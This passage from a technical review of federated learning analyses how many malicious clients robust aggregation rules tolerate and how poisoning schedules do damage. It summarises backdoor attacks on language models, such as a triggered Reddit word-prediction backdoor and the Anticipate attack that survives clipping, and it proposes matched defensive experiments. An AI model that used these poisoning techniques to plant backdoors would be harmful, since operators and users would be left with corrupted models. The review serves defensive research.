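3. Requiring the bound in step 1 to be at most $\delta/T$ gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{D(f/n,\,\varepsilon)}, \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{f}{n} < \frac12.$$

If the right-hand side is larger than $N$, the server has to use every client in every round.

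The condition is awkward to use because $n$ stands on both sides, so Allouah and colleagues also give two explicit thresholds:

$$n_1 = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{D(1/2,\,\varepsilon)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad n_2 = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-\varepsilon)^2},\, \frac{3}{\varepsilon}\right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\delta} \right\rceil + 2.$$

If the sample contains at least $n_1$ clients, at least one value of $f$ below half the sample size satisfies the condition. If it contains at least $n_2$, $f$ can be a fraction of the sample size proportional to $\varepsilon$. The lasting error from malicious clients is then within a constant factor of the best possible, and adding more clients to the sample gives little further protection.

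For a 10% malicious share, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01, $\ln(200{,}000)$ is 12.21 and $D(1/2, 0.1)$ is 0.511. The quotient is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 clients. For the same run with other malicious shares, the formulas give:

| Global malicious share | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
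| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The population size enters the two formulas only as an upper limit on the thresholds. Twenty-six clients are 17% of a federation of 150 but a negligible part of a million phones. Running for 5,000 rounds instead of 500 raises the 26 only to 31, because $T$ appears only inside a logarithm. The number of clients that must be sampled becomes large mainly when the malicious share is close to one half.

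The second threshold is high for small malicious shares because $f$ must then also be a small fraction of the sample, and the malicious fraction reliably stays below such a limit only in a large sample. The larger sample gives the operator a much tighter guarantee. With a 10% malicious share, $f$ has to be over 40% of a sample of 26 clients, while the condition allows $f = 67$, or 18%, for a sample of 369. The lower limit on the robustness constant $\kappa$, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for any rule, falls from 2.75 at $n = 26$ and $f = 11$ to 0.29 at $n = 369$ and $f = 67$.

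#### How tight the first threshold is

Allouah and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. In a large enough population, if

$$n < \frac{\ln(T/3\delta)}{D(1/2,\,\varepsilon)+2} - 1,$$

then no $f$ below half the sample keeps the risk within $\delta$. Since this limit also grows with the logarithm of $T/\delta$, they call $n_1$ tight up to a constant factor.

The constant isn't small, though. For 10% malicious clients and 500 rounds, the result rules out only samples of one or two clients, while $n_1$ is 26. By exact calculation, the smallest sample that meets the 1% target lies between these. In a large population, sampling 17 clients with $f = 8$ gives a 0.6% risk over the run, 18 clients just miss the target, and every size from 19 upwards meets it. At 26 clients with $f = 12$, the actual risk is about 0.015%, far below the formula's 1% bound. The formula is good for planning,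 but the exact sum takes only a few lines of code and often permits a smaller sample or a lower $f$.

### What the experiments add

Allouah and colleagues applied the thresholds to two image tasks, each with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 99% confidence. For FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer, they drew 26 clients per round over 500 rounds and report a tolerated number of 11. For CIFAR-10, they drew 29 clients per round over 1,500 rounds and report 13. The printed condition gives 12 and 14 for these cases. The reported values are still safe, because the Chernoff bound covers the chance of reaching $f$, and reaching 12 means exceeding 11.

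The exact sum allows a still smaller $f$. With 15 malicious clients out of 150 and draws of 26, setting $f = 9$ is enough to keep the risk over 500 rounds at about 0.4%. This reduces the lower limit on $\kappa$ from 2.75 to 1.1 without additional communication.

The test in which training failed below 30 clients per round also used FEMNIST, with 30 of 150 clients malicious. For that 20% share, $n_1$ is 57, so training worked with about half the clients that the formula requires. The figure of 30 is approximate because the test included no sizes between 26 and 31.

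The experimenters also built the failure into the test by setting every parameter of the model to zero whenever the malicious count exceeded $f$. A network of this type with all its parameters at zero passes no signal from layer to layer, and ordinary training can't recover it, so one exposed round was enough to end a run. This is a fair stand-in for the worst case, but it measures how often exposed rounds occur, not how much damage a real attacker does in one. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a server can limit that damage by clipping updates, which means shortening the long ones.

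In the detailed set-up, $f$ was one less than half the sample, rounded down. The exact sum then gives the chance of at least one exposed round in 500 as 88% with 16 clients per round, 61% with 21, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31. A run that failed at 26 clients would have been unlucky. Allouah and colleagues themselves drew 26 clients per round in a later FEMNIST test, again with 30 malicious clients, and accuracy against the stronger attacks rose as clients did more local training. The risk therefore seems to fall steeply between about 16 and 26 clients per round, rather than suddenly at 30.

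Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that the required samples are too large when communication is expensive. The objection is strong for small federations. In their tests, 5 of 25 clients are malicious. For that share $n_1$ is 57, so all 25 clients would have to take part in every round. They also object that the method offers no protection once malicious clients form a majority of a sample.

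Experiments by Otsuka and colleagues show how quickly a malicious majority can occur. Each client took part in a round with a fixed probability. At a probability of 10%, two standard training methods combined with a robust aggregation rule met a malicious majority and collapsed within the first epoch, or pass through the data, on CIFAR-10. We can calculate that malicious clients outnumber honest ones in 7.4% of such rounds, or about one in 13. At 50%, on the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, the same methods lasted until the third epoch. The calculated rate of malicious majorities in that setting is only 0.05%, or about one round in 2,200. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but training collapsed sooner in the setting where the calculation predicts more frequent malicious majorities. Otsuka and colleagues propose reusing stored updates from absent clients instead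 of drawing more clients, so their method is one of the defences that rely on history.

### Rounds that come out too small

A server can draw ten clients but receive only eight updates, which lowers the largest $f$ to 3. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious and dropouts are random, the chance of an exposed round rises from 0.15% with ten updates to about 0.5% with eight. The operator should therefore calculate the risk from the number of updates that arrive.

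Maric and Abbas modelled rounds whose size varies much more than this. Each of 200 clients, 30 of them malicious, takes part independently with probability $p$. A round counts as exposed if at least 33% of its participants are malicious. They calculated the probability of an exposed round by averaging over all possible round sizes, excluding empty rounds. At 2% participation, or four clients per round on average, over 21% of rounds were exposed, although only 15% of all clients were malicious. Simulations of 50,000 rounds per setting matched these calculations.

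More than half of that 21% comes from rounds with at most three participants, exactly one of them malicious. One in three is just over the 33% limit, so the figure depends heavily on the exact limit. Exposure also doesn't always rise as participation falls. At extremely low participation, almost every non-empty round has a single client, who is malicious 15% of the time, so the exposure rate would fall back towards 15%.

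The preprint then measures damage on a simple estimation problem, using 300 rounds, a coordinate-wise median and malicious clients that reverse the sign of their updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 at 30% participation but stayed near 0.01 at 3%, or six clients on average. The text gives an exposure rate of about 21% for the 3% case too, but its formula yields about 16%. The preprint is roughly edited, and its results come from simulated clients without a neural network, so its figures are best taken as illustrations of the mechanism.

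#### Skipping and buffering

One remedy is to set a minimum round size. Maric and Abbas had the server discard every round with fewer than eight updates. The error then fell smoothly, but training needed nearly all 300 rounds to settle. Their model implies that at 3% participation about 75% of rounds have fewer than eight clients and are discarded, which explains the delay.

The protection is also less complete than the smooth curve suggests. About 10% of the rounds that the server keeps still exceed the 33% limit, down from 16%. The drop is proportionally larger for rounds where malicious clients send at least half of the updates, which is enough to break a median. These rounds fall from 4.9% of all rounds to 1.1% of the kept ones. Because the server keeps so few rounds, their number over the whole run falls from about 15 to fewer than one.

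The other remedy is to buffer updates until at least eight have arrived and then combine them. In the simulation, this was about as fast at first as using every round, and it avoided the late jumps in error. With six clients per round on average, the server usually waits only one or two rounds. However, some buffered updates come from clients that trained on an older model, and a more cautious minimum makes these updates older. For a 15% malicious share, 50 aggregations and 99% confidence, the minimum $n_1$ is 32, which takes five or six rounds to collect. The server should also count each client only once per buffer. Otherwise, a malicious client that reports every round will take up more of the buffer than an honest client, which reports less often.

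The software should enforce whatever minimum the operator chooses. Saranraj and colleagues tested a case with 20 clients, six of them malicious, in which only two clients took part in each round. Their median took the lower of the two values in each coordinate, and accuracy stayed at exactly 10% for 20 rounds. Two updates can't meet Krum's requirement for any value of $f$, but the standard code ran anyway. By the seventh round it had copied a malicious update into the model, and nearly all of the 545,098 parameters were no longer valid numbers. A version that checked the requirement beforehand refused to run, which Saranraj and colleagues call the right behaviour.

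The same calculation applies when a server collects records of clients over many rounds. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for federated language models, screens new updates against a bank of these records. Its median-based reference is reliable only while fewer than half of the clients in the bank are malicious. Waiting to see every client would take too long, so the server starts screening once the bank covers a chosen number of them. With 1,000 clients, 200 malicious and ten per round, the bank reaches 50 different clients after about five rounds. The chance that at least half of those 50 are malicious is at most about two in a million, compared with 3.2% for a single round of ten. Covering half of all clients would take about 69 rounds.

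## Measuring what bursts, pauses and late attacks do to the model

Only an experiment can measure how much harm malicious updates do and how long it lasts. A participation schedule can affect both through its timing (which rounds the attack falls in), its peak count (the largest number of malicious clients in any round) and its budget. To isolate the effect of one, an experiment must hold the other two constant, but most of the experiments below change at least two at once.

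### Stopping early and starting late

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) compared an attack early in training with one late in training. Each of 50 clients held a random share of one image dataset, either CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes). The server drew five clients per round, took a plain average of their models and stopped after 200 rounds. By default, five clients were malicious and flipped the labels of one class, the source class, for example from airplane to bird. The measure of damage was source-class recall, the share of source-class test images that the model still labels correctly.

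Malicious clients took part only before round 75 in one schedule and only from round 75 onwards in the other, when accuracy was improving more slowly. Recall fell during the early attack but recovered quickly once it stopped, and the final models were about as good as models trained without poisoning, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. After the late attack, final recall in the CIFAR-10 example was about 10 points lower than without poisoning.

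The two schedules differ in the number of malicious updates as well as in timing. Five of the 50 clients are malicious and each round draws five clients, so a round includes 0.5 malicious clients on average. That gives about 37 malicious updates in the early attack and about 63 in the late one. The early attack also left about 125 rounds for honest clients to repair the model, while the late attack left none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a nearly finished model is easier to damage. During the late attack, recall returned to normal just as quickly whenever a round happened to include fewer malicious clients.

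### How much depends on the last round

Because the damage fades so fast, the final model depends heavily on the final draw. The experimenters sorted their runs by whether the last round included a malicious client:

| Data set and relabelling | Final recall, at least one malicious client in last round | Final recall, none in last round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
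| CIFAR-10, automobile as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

Under the default settings, about 42% of final rounds include a malicious client, so two runs with the same attackers and almost the same budget can differ by 38 points in recall of coats. Each setting had ten runs, so each figure in the table averages only a handful of runs, but the gap has the same direction in all six rows. Anyone testing a defence against this kind of attack should average the results over many late rounds instead of reporting the last one. An operator who can vet a small group of clients could also draw the last few rounds from that group alone, although the experiment did not include this.

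The same study found that recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the round before, and rose by a similar amount when it had three or four fewer. Such large changes in the count would be uncommon with the default settings, where a round includes three or more malicious clients about once in 210 rounds. The comparison between consecutive rounds is the most direct evidence that the current count matters in its own right, because neighbouring rounds of the same run are at nearly the same stage of training and have nearly the same past budget.

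The server in these tests used plain averaging, which has no guarantee against any number of malicious clients. With a median or trimmed mean, recall might change little up to some number of malicious clients and a lot beyond it, so the relation measured in these tests shouldn't be assumed to hold for robust rules.

Overall accuracy reflects little of this damage. When 40% of clients were malicious and the attack lasted the whole run, recall for dogs on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, while overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. A burst that ruins one class for a few rounds would barely change overall accuracy, even with only ten classes, but an operator who checked recall for each class would see it.

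#### Making malicious clients more available

From round 75 onwards, the experimenters also raised the probability $\alpha$ that each selected client is malicious, testing values from 0.6 to 0.9. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, recall averaged over the last 125 rounds fell by more than 20 points in some settings, with larger drops at higher $\alpha$. With fewer malicious clients, $\alpha$ made little difference.

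The second result follows from the average number of malicious clients in each round of five. If two of the 50 clients are malicious, that average is 1.9 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 2.0 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the attacker has almost nothing to gain from greater availability. If five are malicious, the average rises from 3 to 4.5, and the budget over 125 rounds rises from about 375 malicious updates to about 560. Because greater availability raises both the average and the budget, we can't tell from the test which did the harm. With five malicious clients, even the lowest setting gives them a majority in the average round, which would also defeat a median.

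The runs with a constant pool have a similar limitation. When dogs were relabelled as cats, recall fell by 7.9 points with 10% malicious clients, 25.4 with 20% and 49.5 with 30%. The loss grew faster than the share of malicious clients, but a larger pool raises both the budget and the likely number of malicious clients in a single round, so these runs can't separate the two effects.

### Backdoors that outlast the attack

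The effect of label flipping fades quickly because honest clients keep correcting it, and every honest client in that experiment had correctly labelled airplanes to train on. Honest clients seldom or never have the inputs that a backdoor targets, so their updates correct it less.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, measured how long a backdoor lasts after a single malicious update. They trained a word-prediction model on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with each user as a client and 100 clients drawn per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and used model replacement with a scaling factor of 100. They repeated the attack at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000, when the model was converging,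 tended to last a long time.

Their explanation is that early in training, honest clients all teach the model the same common patterns, so their updates add up to a large change that overwrites the parameters holding the backdoor. Later, each honest client's update mostly reflects peculiarities of its own data, which largely cancel in the average, so the backdoor's parameters move little.

This comparison isolates timing better than the others because the attacker always submits one update in one round, and only the round changes. But it covers only one backdoor sentence, and other results in the same study show how much persistence depends on the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car lasted better than one triggered by green cars, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues think are closer to the honest clients' data. In the word task, backdoors with a common opening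 such as "like driving" faded sooner, but even the "like driving" backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds.

The image backdoors' success fell after insertion and then rose again. This happened because the attacker had trained in small steps and ended at a model with the backdoor, but very similar models lacked it. Honest clients took larger steps and moved the model away from that point, but later training usually brought the backdoor back. A single measurement shortly after an attack can therefore understate its effect.

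#### How little budget a backdoor needs

In runs with repeated attacks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% attack success rate on the word task, averaged over 100 rounds, with 0.01% of clients malicious, or about eight of 83,293. Each round draws 100 clients, so those eight would submit about one update in total over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled one client in 100 did as well as one who controlled 20 but only poisoned their data. One client would submit about ten updates in 100 rounds, and 20 clients about 200, so the type of attack can matter more than a twentyfold difference in the number of malicious clients.

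Peak count made no difference here because malicious clients drawn in the same round divided the backdoored update between them, so together they had the same effect as one. A defence that limits how much each client can contribute, such as clipping, makes the count matter because the attacker can no longer rely on a single update. When the server clipped updates, added random noise and drew 1,000 clients, the attack still worked for some sentences if at least 50 of those clients were malicious.

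### Attacking in scattered rounds

An attacker whose client the server picks at random can't count on attacking in consecutive rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) introduced an attack for this situation, called Anticipate, in which the attacker plans for the honest updates that will follow its own:

1. The attacker starts from the current global model and proposes a malicious update.
2. It simulates the next $k$ rounds of training, using its own data in place of the honest clients' data. The proposed update enters only the first simulated round.
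3. It measures how well the backdoor works after every simulated round, and how well the model still does its normal task.
4. It adjusts the update to improve the total over all $k$ rounds, then repeats the simulation with fresh samples of its data.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the malicious model $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_i) + L_{\text{normal}}(\theta_i) \right],$$

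where $\theta_i$ is the simulated global model after $i$ rounds and depends on $\theta_{\text{mal}}$, and each $L$ is a loss. An older attack based on the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues served as the baseline. It optimises only the attacker's own model and ignores what honest clients will do to it.

Both attacks faced plain averaging with clipping, and each attack round had one malicious client among ten. In the scattered schedule, the experimenters picked 100 attack rounds at random from the first 500 (50 for the Reddit task), and training then continued without attacks to round 2,000. They compared this with attacks in consecutive rounds. The figures give the attack success rate averaged over the rounds after the last attack, across five runs:

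| Task | Older attack, consecutive | Older attack, scattered | Anticipate, consecutive | Anticipate, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data | 63.7% | 47.6% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 71.0% | 59.4% | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 11.3% | 11.0% | 27.8% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, tone of tweets | 27.9% | 26.9% | 36.9% | 29.9% |

The two attacks have the same budget and peak count within each schedule, so the comparison is fair. Planning ahead gains 26 points on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data when the rounds are scattered, but only four when they are consecutive. In one run on that task, only 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious, yet Anticipate still succeeded about 60% of the time at the end of training, about 1,500 rounds after the attack window ended.

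The comparison between schedules is much less reliable. The main text gives 30 consecutive attack rounds for CIFAR-10, 50 for Reddit and 100 for Sentiment140, while a figure caption gives 100, 30 and 50. If the text is right, the scattered CIFAR-10 attack had more than three times as many attack rounds as the consecutive one. If the caption is right, the numbers match for CIFAR-10 but not for the two language tasks. The schedules also end at different stages of training. Still, the older attack did worse on all four tasks when its rounds were scattered, while Anticipate did better on three. Long gaps between attacks seem to hurt an attacker who ignores them more than one who plans for them.

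Gaps can also deprive an attacker of information. Neurotoxin, another attack designed to last, normally uses the honest update from the previous round to decide which parameters to leave alone. A client that the server selects only occasionally usually lacks that update. The experimenters had to estimate it from the attacker's own data, and Neurotoxin then lasted longer than the older attack but was slow to take effect.

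The study reports that Krum and the median mitigate Anticipate, an attack designed to defeat only clipping. It provides strong evidence that an attack with a low, irregular number of malicious clients can get past clipping, but it doesn't test exposed rounds because it uses one malicious client per round.

#### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

The language experiments used small models by today's standards. The 2018 study trained a recurrent network with 10 million parameters, and the 2022 study trained transformers with three layers. Federated fine-tuning of a large language model starts from a model that has already learned the common patterns of the language. The reasoning of Bagdasaryan and colleagues implies that honest updates should overwrite less from the first round onwards, so even early backdoors could last. But fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added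 parameters, which all clients update, so honest updates could instead overwrite more. We therefore cannot predict how long a backdoor would survive in such a system from the number of rounds it survived in these older tests.

### A malicious share that falls from 20% to 5%

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, tested a falling number of malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients that all took part in every round. Malicious clients made up 20% of the total in the first quarter of training, 15% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the last.

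Their attack hides an existing attack in a small part of the network. The attacker picks a narrow path through the model (the "pill"), usually one neuron or channel per layer, and poisons only the parameters on that path. The rest of the update imitates an honest one. The attacker then rescales the parts so that the whole update is about as close to the estimated honest average as an ordinary update would be. The table gives the error rates when the pill contains a sign-flipping attack, which reverses the direction of the update. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates.

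| Rule | Similar data: constant 10% | Falling | Constant 20% | Heterogeneous data: constant 10% | Falling | Constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 32.0% | 15.3% | 66.7% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 54.3% |
| Median | 32.3% | 25.1% | 52.3% | 36.4% | 85.1% | 52.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 14.8% | 14.6% | 31.4% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 16.2% | 21.6% | 76.4% | 23.9% | 17.7% | 75.4% |
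| Bulyan | 15.1% | 19.5% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 38.4% | 43.0% |

Without an attack, the errors are between 10% and 15%. The falling schedule's share averages 12.5%, a much smaller budget than the constant 20%, so comparing only those two doesn't isolate the effect of timing. If only budget mattered, the falling schedule should do slightly more damage than a constant 10%.

Guo and colleagues tested two versions of the pill attack against seven aggregation methods on both kinds of data. In 15 of the 28 comparisons, the falling schedule produced a lower error than a constant 10%, despite a budget about a quarter larger. This fits the label-flipping results, since the falling schedule has its fewest attackers at the end. In three comparisons, though, it did more damage than a constant 20%. One was the 85.1% error for the median, and the other two involved FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients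 whose updates are inconsistent over time. Such a large exception for the median suggests that results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

Recovery is clearer in the ordinary attacks, without the pill. The trim attack raised the error of plain averaging from 10.9% to 24.3% when a constant 20% of clients were malicious. Under the falling schedule the error was 10.2%, no worse than with no attack, so removing attackers gradually was enough to undo the damage. With the pill, the median's error on similar data was still twice its normal level at the end. Either the earlier damage persisted, or the two or three remaining malicious clients were enough to cause it. A run with a constant 5% would distinguish the two, but the constant-share results are for 10% and 20%. Running the four steps in reverse order would isolate the effect of timing, because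 the budget and the peak count would stay the same.

These schedules can all do this damage without producing an exposed round. With fifty updates, the limit is $f = 24$ for the median and $f = 11$ for Bulyan, and there were never more than ten malicious clients.

#### The same share with a fluctuating count

Guo and colleagues also ran the attacks with 20% of clients malicious and only 20 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. The number of malicious clients then varies from round to round around an average of four, but their average share is still 20%, as with full participation. On average across attacks and defences, the error rates differed by no more than three points from those with a constant count.

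With 20 updates, Bulyan can tolerate at most $f = 4$ malicious clients, and the sampling formula gives five or more in about 35% of rounds. With full participation, there need not be any exposed rounds. Under the pill version of sign-flipping, Bulyan's error on similar data was 35.7% with sampling and 37.9% without. Exceeding the tolerated number in about a third of rounds made no visible difference, perhaps because the attack already worked well when the number of malicious clients was within the limit. Since malicious clients attacked whenever the server drew them, the test doesn't cover an attacker who waits for an exposed round and then sends a much more harmful update.

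### Jamming the same clients or different ones

*Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* compared fixed and varying attacks while keeping the average number of attacked clients the same, which few poisoning experiments have done. Ten radio sensors jointly trained a classifier to tell two types of signal apart. After 100 rounds without jamming, it was right 94.4% of the time. An attacker can jam the uplink, which stops a sensor's model from reaching the server, or the downlink, which stops the sensor from receiving the global model. A sensor that doesn't receive the global model keeps training its own old version and sends that.

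Jamming the downlink of one well-chosen sensor in every round cut accuracy to 63.1%. When the attacker varied the number and choice of jammed sensors but kept the same average, accuracy stayed at 93.6%. (The paper's introduction appears to swap these two figures, since 63.1% is its result for a fixed attack on one sensor.)

The large gap probably has two causes. The first is drift. A sensor that receives nothing from the server drifts further from the global model every round, but one successful download cancels the drift, and a changing attack keeps allowing such downloads. The second is the choice of sensor. Jamming the downlink of the sensor with the most accurate local model gave the 63.1%, while for four of the other nine, accuracy stayed above 93.5%. An attacker who keeps changing targets must use part of the budget on sensors that have little effect on accuracy.

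Neither cause applies fully to poisoning. A malicious client's update can do harm without the client first being cut off for many rounds, and two colluding clients can send the same vector, so it makes little difference to the server's formula which of them takes part. Jamming only removes honest updates or makes them out of date, and can't choose an update's direction. The server also used plain averaging, which has no tolerated number of malicious clients to exceed. The experiment is therefore more relevant to an attacker who blocks honest clients than to one who times malicious updates.

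### Schedules that separate the three effects

A defender can test timing, peak count and budget separately with a few matched runs. Suppose 50 clients all take part in every round, and the server uses a trimmed mean with $f = 7$. The attack content stays the same throughout, and only the schedule changes:

| Schedule | Malicious clients per round | Budget | Peak count | Exposed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
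| Early | 5 in each of rounds 1 to 100 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| Late | 5 in each of rounds 101 to 200 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| Late and concentrated | 10 in every second round from 102 to 200 | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| Late and halved | 5 in every second round from 102 to 200 | 250 | 5 | 0 |

Comparing the early and late schedules tests the effect of timing, provided the tester measures both runs the same number of rounds after the last attack. The tester can measure the early run at rounds 100 and 150 and the late run at rounds 200 and 250, with honest training in between. In each run, the first measurement shows the damage at the end of the attack, and the second shows how much of it honest clients have repaired. Measuring both runs at round 200 would repeat the problem in the 2020 label-flipping test.

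The late schedule has the same peak count as the halved schedule but a different budget, and it has the same budget as the concentrated schedule but a different peak count. The concentrated schedule has to include some pauses, because a higher peak with the same budget leaves fewer rounds to attack in. If the concentrated attack does much more harm than the late one, the tester can repeat both with $f = 10$. The trimmed mean then tolerates all ten malicious clients, so any extra harm that remains can't come from exposed rounds.

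## Choosing an aggregation rule when the malicious count is unknown

A trimmed mean with $f = 7$ is safe against five malicious clients but not against ten, and the server never has the actual count. The sampling formulas give a suitable $f$ only if the operator's estimate of the malicious share is right. The operator can estimate cautiously and accept the drawbacks of a larger $f$, or choose a method that depends less on the estimate.

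### Trimming too few values and too many

Suppose ten honest clients send updates for one parameter. Two of them hold unusual data, perhaps messages in a regional dialect, and send 2.5 and 3.0. The others send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the mean of all ten is 1.0. Now suppose an attacker controls the clients that would have sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean of the seven remaining honest values is still 1.0, so the ideal result is 1.0 in every column of this table:

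| Trimmed mean with | No malicious clients | Three sending −5 | Three sending −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=0$ | 1.00 | −0.80 | −14.3 |
| $f=1$ | 0.86 | −0.75 | −12.0 |
| $f=2$ | 0.70 | −0.58 | −8.1 |
| $f=3$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $f=4$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With $f = 2$, one malicious value stays in the average, and the attacker can do any amount of harm by making it larger. Trimming too many values does limited harm, because the result always stays within the range of the honest values, but the harm recurs in every round. An $f$ of 2 or more removes both dialect users, so the model may never learn from them. Even the correct guess, $f = 3$, gives only 0.25, because the rule drops the three highest honest values along with the three malicious ones.

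The median of ten values is the mean of the fifth and sixth, which is the same as a trimmed mean with $f = 4$. An operator who picks the median to avoid guessing the number of malicious clients is therefore assuming the largest number that trimming allows.

Krum discards more information from honest clients, because it keeps only one update. Gai, Wang and colleagues, in *FedAMM*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients per round, 20% of them malicious. Compared with plain averaging, Krum reduced a backdoor's success rate from 94.3% to 6.6%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 79.7% to 35.6%.

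Some aggregation rules don't need to be given the number of malicious clients. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from three that do: Krum, the trimmed mean, and DnC, which removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. Rules that don't need this number still depend on other assumptions. For example, FreqFed keeps the slowly varying part of each update, groups similar ones and averages the largest group, so it works only if honest clients form that group.

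### Combining rules that fail in different circumstances

No single rule resisted every attack in the tests by Yue and colleagues, so they had the server hold several rules and choose among them. Their first version, Hybrid-R, needs a small set of trusted reference examples on the server. Each round runs as follows:

1. The server applies every rule in its set to the same updates, which gives one candidate update per rule.
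2. It adds each candidate to the current model and measures the loss on the reference examples.
3. It adopts the candidate with the lowest loss.

With rules $A_1, \dots, A_J$ and reference set $D_0$, the chosen rule is

$$\arg\min_{A_j}\; \ell\big(w_t + A_j(u_1,\dots,u_n);\, D_0\big).$$

Hybrid-NR is for servers without reference data. Each rule again produces a candidate, and a final rule, normally FreqFed, combines the candidates. Since FreqFed averages the largest group of candidates, this version should work when most of the rules withstand the attack and therefore produce similar candidates.

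A hybrid that includes Krum or the trimmed mean still needs an assumed number of malicious clients, $f$, for each of those rules. With reference data, the server could include the trimmed mean several times, once for each possible $f$, and choose the candidate with the lowest loss on that data.

The 2024 experiments used 30 clients, 100 rounds and 100 reference examples, on two image tasks and one task of recognising human activities. Yue and colleagues measured damage as the drop in test accuracy. Both hybrids kept the average drop across attacks on the image tasks well below ten points, even with 30% to 50% of clients malicious. In another test, two groups of attackers used different methods in the same round. FreqFed withstood each method alone but failed against the combination, while the hybrids withstood it.

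They also held up when the attackers switched methods between rounds. That test is the closest to a changing attacker, but it varied the type of attack within the run. The malicious share appears to have changed only between runs, although the paper points out that real shares can fluctuate.

Hybrid-R's server uses the same 100 reference examples in every round, so it can come to favour updates that suit only those examples. Yue and colleagues suggest this is one reason Hybrid-R sometimes did worse than Hybrid-NR, and they found that larger reference sets reduced the damage. A low reference loss also doesn't rule out a backdoor.

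TrapSetter, an attack from the same paper, searches for a model that is close to an honestly trained one but performs badly. When at least 30% of clients were malicious, it reduced the hybrids' accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did. The extra computation is modest. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.33 seconds, compared with 0.30 for Krum alone, and the server can run the rules in parallel.

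### Drawing a rule at random

Many strong attacks target a particular aggregation rule. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, studied a server that keeps a secret list of rules and picks one at random each round, after the clients have sent their updates. The server therefore often uses a different rule from the one an attack targets.

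Suppose an attack aimed at the fourth of four rules produces error coefficients of 1, 1, 1 and 9. A server that always uses the fourth rule gets a coefficient of 9, while one that picks a rule uniformly at random gets 3 on average. Keeping the list of rules secret matters because an attacker who knows it can test attacks against all four and choose the one with the highest average coefficient. A fixed rule is weaker than a random draw even if it is secret, since the attacker can keep trying attacks until one works.

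Random choice helps only if the sound rules are likely enough. Zhao and colleagues count a rule as defeated when its output no longer points in the general direction of the honest mean, as measured by the inner product of the two. Let $a$ be the largest backward product among the defeated rules, taken as a positive number, and $b$ the smallest forward product among the sound ones. Progress is positive on average if

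$$P(\text{drawing a sound rule}) > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In the example with three clients sending −50, the trimmed mean gives −8.1 with $f = 2$ and 0.25 with $f = 3$. A server choosing randomly between these two settings would need to choose $f = 3$ more than 97% of the time. Random choice therefore can't make up for including a rule whose output an attacker can move arbitrarily far.

The convergence theorem also limits the malicious count. If $h_{\max}$ is the largest malicious count in any round of the run and $n$ is the number of clients drawn, it requires

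$$h_{\max} < \frac{n}{2}.$$

The condition must hold in the worst round, not just on average, so the theorem doesn't cover a run with a malicious majority in even one round. The robustness coefficients in the error bound must also hold for $h_{\max}$ malicious clients. An operator who draws a rule at random therefore still has to estimate the largest malicious count.

In the main experiments, the server drew 40 of 200 clients per round, and 2.5% to 10% of all clients were malicious. The malicious count varied within a run only because of this sampling. Bulyan can tolerate at most nine malicious updates out of 40, and even with 10% of clients malicious, only about one round in 700 exceeds that limit. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about rounds with more malicious updates than a rule can tolerate, provided that each rule used its largest $f$. Against attacks aimed at particular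 rules, the secret random draw did better than any fixed rule that the attacker knew. A weighted draw, which favours results that resemble an update the server has trained on its own trusted data, did better still.

### Adjusting to the spread of the current updates

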